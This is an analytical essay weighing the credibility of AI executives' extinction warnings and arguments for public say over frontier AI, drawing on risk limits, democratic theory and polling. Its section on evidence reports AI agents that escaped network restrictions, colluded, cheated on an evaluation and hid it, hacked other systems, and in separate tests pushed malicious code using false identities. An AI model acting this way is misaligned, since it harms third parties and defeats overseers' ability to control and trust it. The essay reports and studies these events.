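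Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the danger, but thinks their view became standard there partly because it was useful. Awe brings in funding, and a slowdown could give some companies more time to raise revenue before selling shares. In her account, money flows to sincere people whose beliefs are good for business, and the public hears a great deal from them. The number of warnings would then be a poor guide to the danger, even if every speaker is honest.

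### What it costs to speak

Resignations are harder to explain as advertising. Coxon left the AI industry altogether (Hajdari, 2026, Euronews). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has advertised junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, which suggests how much pay someone with Coxon's experience gives up by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026).

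James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, doubts that people lose so much by warning about AI. In The Blaze (2026) he writes that alarm about AI has become "a route to celebrity and political influence". He also wants Coxon to say which decisions endangered people and to give evidence that they did. Both points have some merit, although Coxon gave up a large audience when he withdrew from a planned event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

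A sacrifice also shows only that the person believes the warning. People have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular date. Suppose many AI researchers would believe in the danger whether or not it existed, so that the chance of a warning backed by a sacrifice when there is no danger is 20% instead of 5%. The same resignation would then raise the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to only about 10%. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on how likely such a warning is when there is no danger, which nobody can measure.

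Some warnings are stronger evidence because they embarrass the company. American courts normally exclude hearsay but make an exception for some statements that damage the person who made them, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. A cynic could read Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone as an advertisement for AI's power. His admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is much harder to read that way, especially since the company was about to sell shares.

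### Rules that shut out rivals

The former Trump adviser David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (2026). He means that frightened politicians will pass rules that protect the leading companies from competition. Audits, lawyers and safety staff cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a rule that only inconveniences Anthropic could put a start-up out of business. Czerniawski adds that large firms also have more influence over the standards.

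Critics of the industry make the same charge. Karpf, who studies political communication, says Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits Anthropic already carries out. Anthropic's rivals would then bear most of the new cost.

But a danger can be real even if someone profits from the rules against it. Seat belt manufacturers profit from seat belt laws, but crashes do kill people. If regulatory capture were the whole explanation, one would expect Anthropic to ask only for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Some of its requests are like that, but Amodei has also proposed that public authorities should be able to block a company from training a model, and that power would affect Anthropic before it affected any start-up.

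The companies do not consistently lobby for strict rules, either. Reuters, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* (2026), wrote that the biggest AI companies want less regulation or want to shape it. A couple of weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang took part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the United States encouraged other countries to take a hands-off approach.

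The fear of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to keep companies from drafting their own rules, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger. It also applies much more to executives than to researchers who have quit and no longer have a market position to defend.

### Attention to present harms

Lennard (2026) thinks it hardly matters what the executives believe. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, she argues that talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

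Other critics make similar points. The Nation's article describes AI that does exactly what people ask of it, such as Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to list people to kill in Gaza. A Scientific American piece responding to the 2023 extinction statement listed the harms of wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Houser borrows the writer Dan Davies' term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody is responsible. She thinks the idea of superintelligence works this way, because the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are doing now.

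These arguments are about where attention should go, not whether the warnings are true. A company could use a real danger to draw attention away from its other failings. But the motive Lennard describes is one more reason a company might warn without good grounds, so it weakens the testimony somewhat.

The argument also assumes that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, but experiments have found little sign of this. Houser herself is glad the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. She points to new action by states and cities and to a bipartisan safety bill in Congress, though the bill had stalled. Many of the remedies for present harms and extinction risks also overlap. For example, if the law makes a company pay for the harm its AI agents do, the company has a reason to prevent small harms as well as large ones.

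### Alarms that came to little

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Amodei was then OpenAI's research director. The company released the full model later that year and no disaster followed. GPT-2 now looks primitive. Czerniawski cites the episode as a reason to demand better evidence for the next warning.

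A speaker's record matters. If someone has raised the alarm too easily before, the reader should assume that he would probably do so again. If she raises her estimate of the chance that he would give a warning that carries little risk for him, even without any danger, from 50% to 70%, then hearing the warning raises her estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to less than 6%.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned spam and fakes, so it is a poor example of a failed forecast of catastrophe. Within a few years, people were using better models to produce plenty of spam and fakes. The warning was early, and acting on it made the public wait a few months for the text generator.

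Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so the failure of every such forecast so far doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organization RAND, has a different objection. In *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues examined three possible routes: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but they thought anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles.

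Vermeer's criticism applies directly to a figure like Hubinger's 10%. It applies less to a warning that people can check within a few years, such as Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

### A small world

Agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. If five people independently gave the warning from the earlier example, which a speaker risks little by giving, a reader who started at 5% should move to about 36%. If four of them were repeating the fifth, she should move only to 8%, as she would after one warning. The AI leaders' warnings fall somewhere between these two cases, and a critic can reasonably place them close to the second.

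Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world". Many of its members share the ideas that O'Connell heard a decade ago. Houser traces some of these ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She notes that organizations in this world have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She says they are credulous towards insiders, whether those insiders promote AI or fear it, but put critics in a "sceptics box".

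Publicity makes the problem worse. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, although he was more senior and Fortune considers his message nearly identical. The difference reflects the public mood and is not further evidence for Coxon's warning.

The best reply is that some scientists outside the companies agree. Yoshua Bengio does not work for a frontier AI company. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, says that serious losses of control are already happening. None of them needs to sell a model, so advertising and capture are poor explanations for what they say.

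Even so, they are not fully independent. They read the same research as the people inside the companies and have stated their views so publicly that changing their minds would be awkward. LeCun, who has much the same expertise, thinks the fear is nonsense. Their agreement with the companies mainly shows that a competent person can reach this view without a financial reason.

### Sincere and still unfit to decide

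Much of the dispute is about whether the leaders mean what they say. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, and trusts Altman and Musk less. But he says Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects the company to revise its safety proposals whenever they get in its way.

Anthropic went ahead with the listing in November but also postponed training its next model, so the concern does sometimes affect the business. Both decisions are consistent with Karpf's main point, that concern and self-interest can exist in the same person. A judge who owns shares in a company must step aside from its cases, however honest she is. The rule means nobody has to work out how far her interest has influenced her, which she may not know herself.

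If Amodei is sincere, his testimony is stronger evidence, but it does not give him a special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Karpf concludes that the industry should not design its own regulation even if its leaders mean well.

### Newport's dilemma

In June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on self-improving AI, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Dear AI Companies*, which accuses the companies of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist.

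Newport then argues that the companies condemn themselves whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, the only moral response is to stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. After Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon, Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they described building something they regard as a weapon of mass destruction and showed no interest in stopping.

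The companies would reject the first half of the dilemma because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead if they stop. The comparison with Ford is misleading here. A burning truck mostly endangers the people in and around it, and Ford can remove that danger by recalling its trucks. If Anthropic closed, the danger from other companies' models would remain. But that justifies continuing only if Anthropic's presence makes the outcome safer.

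As a remedy, Newport wants the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits and say they have no intention of causing existential damage. One reader of his blog replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the grave risks of their business and worked hard to conceal them. The drawback of Newport's remedy is that if the public punishes companies for warning about risks, they will learn to keep quiet, and outsiders will know less.

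Newport does not expect superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build it and that language models are many innovations short of it. This resembles LeCun's argument about the limits of current systems, which has aged badly. Newport still wants outsiders to intervene, because he thinks the belief in superintelligence makes the companies reckless. He therefore rejects the first form of the argument but accepts much of the second.

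### Evidence that does not rest on anyone's word

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the restrictions on their network access. They communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, cheated on the evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

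This summary comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs.

The panel draws two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers much graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to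 pursue it and an environment that allows it.

The panel explains why the second lesson is worse in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026). A better AI system will usually fail less often from lack of knowledge or random mistakes, but making a system more capable can make the problem worse if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

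The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It said that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel blamed the wrong party, because the system did what OpenAI built it to do. On this view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules unenforced. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Tucker and colleagues also object to reading the agents' messages as signs of intention, since a language model writes whatever is plausible given its training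 and the text before it. They would rather hold companies liable for their conduct than rely on a contested story about catastrophe.

They are right about responsibility, and nothing in the panel's account excuses OpenAI. But the technical problem remains, because weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they hid their cheating. If plausible continuations of human text include hiding evidence, an operator has to expect agents to hide evidence, whatever is happening inside them. The practical disagreement is over whether better security and stronger liability would be enough, and one incident cannot settle that.

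The incident is also weak evidence about extinction. It is strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes evade the people in charge of them, because this has now happened. Extinction would require many further steps, and informed people disagree widely about how far such evasion is from that outcome. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and points out that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no serious incidents.

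The evidence is also less independent than it may look. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR at OpenAI's invitation. Hugging Face, as the victim, had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had some reason to if Thickstun is right that all publicity is good publicity.

Other evidence came from outside the companies. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested advanced agents and found unauthorized actions against real people or online projects in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) cautions that these numbers are not a failure rate for products on sale, because the testers had allowed internet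 access and switched off some safeguards. The institute found no resulting harm.

Outsiders also uncovered some of OpenAI's other incidents. Reuters was the first to report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and security researchers discovered that the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident and called the agents' actions benign. If the company had wanted to use rogue agents as advertising, it would probably have disclosed these incidents itself.

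## Why the public might be owed a say, and why not

The second form of the argument is that the companies should not decide alone, because most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Philosophers have offered two principles that might support this step. One is that people should have a part in decisions that affect them, and the other is that nobody should put others at risk without their consent. Either principle would rule out much of ordinary life if taken literally, and it is difficult to find a version that covers AI companies but still allows people to drive.

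### A part in decisions that affect you

Roman law had a maxim that whatever affects everyone needs everyone's approval. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its modern appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see.

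In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin points out that someone has to decide who belongs to a group before it can vote on anything. The group cannot settle this by a vote, because nobody knows yet who may vote. In practice, countries rely on borders, which are largely accidents of history. Goodin thinks this works tolerably well because neighbors' interests are usually linked. If so, the underlying reason to give a person a vote is that the decision affects her interests.

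It is hard to say whom a decision affects. Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a dangerous model, and only the people whom the decision actually affects may vote. That could be everyone on Earth if the company trains the model, but perhaps little more than the staff and investors if it doesn't. So nobody can tell who was entitled to vote until the vote is over, and the result may depend on who took part. Goodin concludes that everyone whom any possible outcome could affect should have a vote, and he accepts as an ideal that nearly everyone would then vote on nearly everything. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he adds that democracy ideally needs no limit on who votes, but does need some limits on what they vote about.

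Critics see the same conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. It was supposed to define separate electorates, which it cannot do if everyone belongs to all of them. It also seems to give too many people a vote. For example, a baker who opens a shop may ruin the baker next door, who gets no vote on the opening. Some philosophers would give a vote only to people whom a decision coerces. An AI company gives the public no orders, so on that view outsiders have a claim to a say in the governments that regulate the company but not in the company itself. Even supporters disagree about whether votes should be equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several schemes, including one that gives people more weight the more a decision affects them and one that gives everyone the same total to divide among decisions.

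Most of these objections are weaker when a decision could kill everyone. The older baker loses customers he had no right to keep, but the victim of a catastrophe loses her life. How to weight each person's say hardly matters if everyone alive has the same thing at stake. And if Goodin is right that democracy should limit what people vote on, the public could have a say in the few decisions that risk catastrophe and none in subscription prices. But the principle leaves open whether that say should be advice, a veto or something in between.

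### Risk without consent

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether, if a harm would violate someone's rights, exposing them to even a slight chance of it would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains why the answer can't always be yes. Every driver slightly raises the chance that someone in town will die. If imposing a risk required everyone's consent, any resident could forbid any other to drive, and vetoes like this would bring society to a halt.

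The entry therefore describes a right not to be exposed to risk, but one that other considerations can override. It is hard to say when they do. A cut-off at some low probability looks arbitrary in a tradition that counts the theft of a single penny as a violation of rights. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, appeals instead to reciprocity, as when drivers expose each other to danger. He extends this to exchanges of different risks and benefits, so that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

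AI companies could try to meet this standard by pointing to AI's benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. A farmer in Malawi exposes Anthropic's shareholders to no comparable danger, but she might one day get a better malaria vaccine from AI. But Hansson asks for a system that works to the farmer's advantage, and so far that advantage is mostly a forecast. She has no vote over the companies and no reliable way to claim a share of what they earn.

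Hansson's standard would not necessarily give her a vote either. A government could protect her by capping the risk, or by making the companies pay into a fund, without asking her opinion. The lack of consent is a better argument for limits than for participation. It is still relevant to participation because someone has to set the limits, and a company that profits from the risk has a conflict of interest.

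### A hundred times the British limit

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has set numerical limits of this kind. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly chance of death below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. Above 1 in 10,000 a year, a risk that others impose on members of the public "in the wider interest of society" is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

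Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. Since everyone would die, each person's chance of dying this way would also be about 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times HSE's limit.

| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Each person's yearly risk | Position on HSE's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 100 | 100 times the limit |
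| 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the limit |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 0.001% | About 1 in a million | At the edge of broadly acceptable |

Hubinger could be too pessimistic by a factor of 100, and the risk would still be at the limit.

The comparison leaves out the benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more. It puts a person's background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so a further 1% a year from AI would roughly double it. AI would have to eliminate every other cause of death to leave that person no more likely to die during that decade. For someone who counts future generations, benefits that lasted for centuries could still outweigh the risk, but extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

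Hubinger's estimate is also a judgment about systems that do not exist yet, whereas an engineer can base the risk from a gas boiler on records of thousands of boilers. HSE calls its figures guidelines and admits that they "rarely bite". Most industries do far better than the limits require, and public concern often decides whether a risk is acceptable before the limits come into play. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below even the lower boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping simple safety checks to save money.

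A 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction is clearly worse than 8 billion people each running a separate 1-in-10,000 risk, even though each person's risk is the same. The separate risks would kill about 800,000 people in a year, and humanity would go on. Under HSE's criterion for large accidents, one that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The 1% figure is 50 times that, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50 in the criterion. HSE developed this criterion for places like chemical works and warns against applying it to very different hazards, so the comparison shows only that the ordinary limit is too lenient for extinction.

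Finally, Hubinger's figure covers every company's AI. Any one company adds less risk than that, and Anthropic would argue that its own presence reduces the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many AI organizations judge their risk against a baseline in this way but choose different baselines. Their rules also mostly depend on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to kill people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation, by contrast, has a ceiling of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours.

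### Permission, principles and a test

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that the public should decide whether anyone should build AGI at all before it discusses guardrails. They write that AGI is a choice, and that a few people at a few companies are making it for everyone. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still sets the agenda and decides where those views count, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, financial interests will ultimately determine its decisions.

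Their second argument would hold even if AGI were perfectly safe. If AI governed better than people do, societies would be tempted to let it carry out their decisions, then choose the tasks, and eventually set the priorities. Democracy would then be over in practice, even though nobody had seized power. Experience with automation also suggests that people who only supervise a machine often fail to step in when they need to.

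Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI unilaterally, but this isn't self-evident. Democracies let private companies develop the smartphone without a vote, and most people don't consider that undemocratic. The argument also needs to claim that AGI is different in scale or harder to undo. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back, which is encouraging, but cloning was easier to hold back because far less money depended on it.

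In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders addresses people who already work at AI companies. He spent three years on alignment at OpenAI before he resigned. While the company was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, he and others wanted it to promise not to release systems in the most dangerous category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might endanger the world if it thought that was right. The company did make the commitment, but Saunders remained uneasy that the chief executive had the main say on whether a system was safe enough.

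The first of his eight principles is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At the very least, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part, and he thinks years spent making a system safe can bias a person as much as money can. Another principle is not to impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests the benefits might need to be ten times the harms, to allow for errors in the calculation, and wants independent reviewers to check the case. He compares this to the first atomic test in 1945, before which physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He could accept that test because their evidence was overwhelming, but thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. A tenfold margin might well stop every honest developer, which is a problem if dishonest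 ones carry on.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask for much less. They want every organization that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

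An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. If the organization has never used or tested a stop, it may admit that instead. The number could be how many decisions changed after being challenged, which according to the paper is more informative than a count of stops.

OpenAI does fairly well on the first question. Its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On the second question, Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no laboratory that has described who outside the company can stop anything. Anthropic's trust, which must approve certain decisions, is the closest to an exception.

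A company could satisfy all four requirements and still make a reckless decision, because the test shows only whether someone is in a position to object. The paper states openly that it is not a call to slow down. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might benefit if companies adopted the idea. Still, a company can publish its answers without waiting for a new law or its rivals' agreement.

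### The case against

A defender of the companies can grant that the public has a claim to a say and still think that acting on it would make everyone less safe. Whether a model is safe to train may depend on how closely its written reasoning matches what it is actually doing, and most people cannot judge that. A public panel that judged wrongly could approve a dangerous model or delay a useful medicine for years.

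The usual answer is that engineers estimate the risk and the public or its representatives decide whether it is worth taking, a decision that requires no engineering expertise. Britain did this with the chemical and oil installations on Canvey Island. Experts reported on the danger to nearby residents, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Health and Safety Executive later drew on that judgment to set its limit on the risk of large accidents. But this approach works only if the experts have something definite to report. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which otherwise favors forums where people treat AGI as a choice, points out that nobody can know the trade-offs of AGI in advance. That weakens both the case for asking a panel and the companies' claim to know best.

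Secrecy is a more practical problem. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon would help that person make it, and each outsider with access is another person for thieves and spies to target. Saunders accepts that some information must stay secret, but wants secrecy used to shut others out only when real intelligence points to a specific threat. Companies can also ask about hypothetical cases ahead of time, without revealing what they have built. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish that a decision was made and who made it, and leave the evidence with an independent supervisor. Under arrangements like these, a few cleared people could inspect a model, but the public still could not judge the evidence.

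Consultation also takes time. A citizen panel may need months to learn about a question, and a company may release several models in that time. Stock exchanges face a similar problem, so they decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. A legislature could likewise set the test results at which training must stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Events at OpenAI show why this might matter. Its engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. If insiders with full access needed two months, outsiders can hardly expect to be faster. Even with rules made in advance, someone still has to deal quickly with dangers that nobody foresaw.

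The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Outsiders can most easily restrain the companies that let them in, and these are probably the more careful ones. If a panel stopped Anthropic while a less scrupulous company carried on, the public would have given that company the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that binding stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, as many treaties do. Saunders wants anyone who claims to be in a race to check how close the rival really is, write down when they would stop, and make a serious attempt at negotiation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that democracies that rush AI into their national security systems to keep a lead move toward the autocratic standards they fear in China.

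The danger that a careless rival wins remains. But a company in the race is a biased judge of whether the rival is close and whether it's really less careful. If both are true, the public should have its say through a government or a treaty that can bind all the companies. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes furthest in this direction. It calls for a worldwide halt to the race and says that any plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is not a real plan.

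Moving the decision to governments could still leave most of the world without a say. Several of the leading companies are based in the United States, where only about one person in 25 lives. Fung and Gray, who edited a volume on the all-affected principle, describe how democracies organized by territory leave outsiders with no democratic way to protect their interests. American voters might accept a risk to the whole world to stay ahead of China, and people elsewhere might then be worse off than if a cautious company had decided. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the international inspectorate and treaty of nuclear arms control as models. Until something similar exists for AI, this objection has no good answer, but it also applies to the companies, which decide for the world and answer to even fewer people.

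### Speaking for people who did not choose you

Opponents of outside participation can fairly object that nobody elected the campaigners, professors and reporters who want to take part. Tristan Harris, for example, complains that six people are deciding for eight billion, but those eight billion did not choose him to speak for them either.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the standard account of what it means to represent someone. It distinguishes four senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. In the formal sense, a representative gets her authority from a procedure such as an election, and the people she represents can hold her to account. In the descriptive sense, she resembles them. In the symbolic sense, they accept her as standing for them. In the substantive sense, she acts in their interests. A person can represent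 others in one sense but not the others. A dictator may symbolize the nation, and a good doctor acts in the interests of patients who did not elect her.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin has studied informal representatives, who speak for a group without having been elected or formally selected. Someone becomes one when an audience treats her as speaking for the group, for instance by inviting her to a hearing on its behalf. She may not want this role or even know she has it. Journalists and politicians therefore help create self-appointed spokesmen when they choose whom to call.

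| Outside voice | What it could claim to represent | Pitkin's sense | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | People's interest in an accurate account of the danger | Substantive | Other experts, and whoever appoints or pays them |
| Journalists | People's interest in knowing what companies do | Substantive | Editors, owners, readers and the courts |
| Citizen panel | The population in miniature | Descriptive | Hardly anyone once the panel has finished |
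| Trustees | A stated purpose, or the people it should benefit | Substantive | The terms of the trust and whoever can change them |
| Elected government | Its own citizens | Formal | Voters and the courts |

The objection that experts and journalists are self-appointed is strong when they want to make decisions, but has little force when they only want to inform. A reporter who reveals a hidden accident needs to be right, and it makes little difference whether she represents anyone. The same is true of an expert who inspects a model. But a body that can block a model for everyone needs more than competence to justify its power, because it is using that power over people who may disagree with it.

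The members of a citizen panel resemble the public at first, but they come to know more than the public does and may reach conclusions that most people would reject. Pitkin thought that this kind of representation, which she called descriptive, left no room for accountability, since nobody can punish a person for failing to be typical. People have long disagreed about whether elected politicians should follow their voters' wishes or their own judgment. Voters' wishes about AGI may be too unsettled to follow. Pitkin's compromise was that representatives should serve people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes, so that people would not normally object to their representatives' actions.

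The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. In one, people can punish a representative who serves them badly. In the other, the representative has to explain to them what she did and why. Elections mainly provide the first, which is usually a strong reason to prefer governments to the alternatives. Voters could punish a government that ignored a warning like the Hugging Face breach. But nobody would be left to vote after human extinction, so the public would need an explanation of any decision about that risk before it was made.

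## What surveys say about the risk and who should decide

Pollsters have asked the public for its opinion on building AGI many times, mostly in the United States. Americans are worried about AI and do not want the companies to decide alone. They are much less sure who should decide instead, and their answers depend heavily on which options the pollster offers.

### AI researchers

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent was less alarmed than Evan Hubinger, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, so wording affects specialists' answers too.

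The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project of the Forecasting Research Institute, asks experts and the public to predict AI's progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the experts consistently expected much faster progress than the public. But the public gave AI a better chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 than the experts did, and AI solved one in 2026. If experts can underrate progress in mathematics, a field close to their own, their estimates of extinction risk deserve at least as much caution.

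Experts are also more hopeful than the public about AI's ordinary effects. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 84% of AI experts and 44% of American adults expected AI to improve medical care. A researcher can expect better medical care and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

### How worried the public is

Pollsters usually either choose respondents at random, for instance from a list of addresses (a probability sample), or use people who sign up (an opt-in panel). Some people on opt-in panels answer carelessly. Roser (2026) gives an extreme example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

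Roser compares five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and finds more negative than positive views of AI in each. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio has grown from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

The other 37% or so mostly chose a middle answer, and whether a survey offers one greatly affects the results. Gallup and Bentley University offered one in May, and nearly four in ten adults said AI did more harm than good while only 9% said it did more good than harm, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University offered no middle answer in March, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Someone with mixed feelings could easily choose the middle answer in the first survey and say they expect more good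 in the second.

In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but "could potentially" includes even a remote chance, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

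Other wordings have produced very different numbers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023 about three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Concern is unlikely to have halved and then risen again, so the pollsters and their questions probably account for much of the difference.

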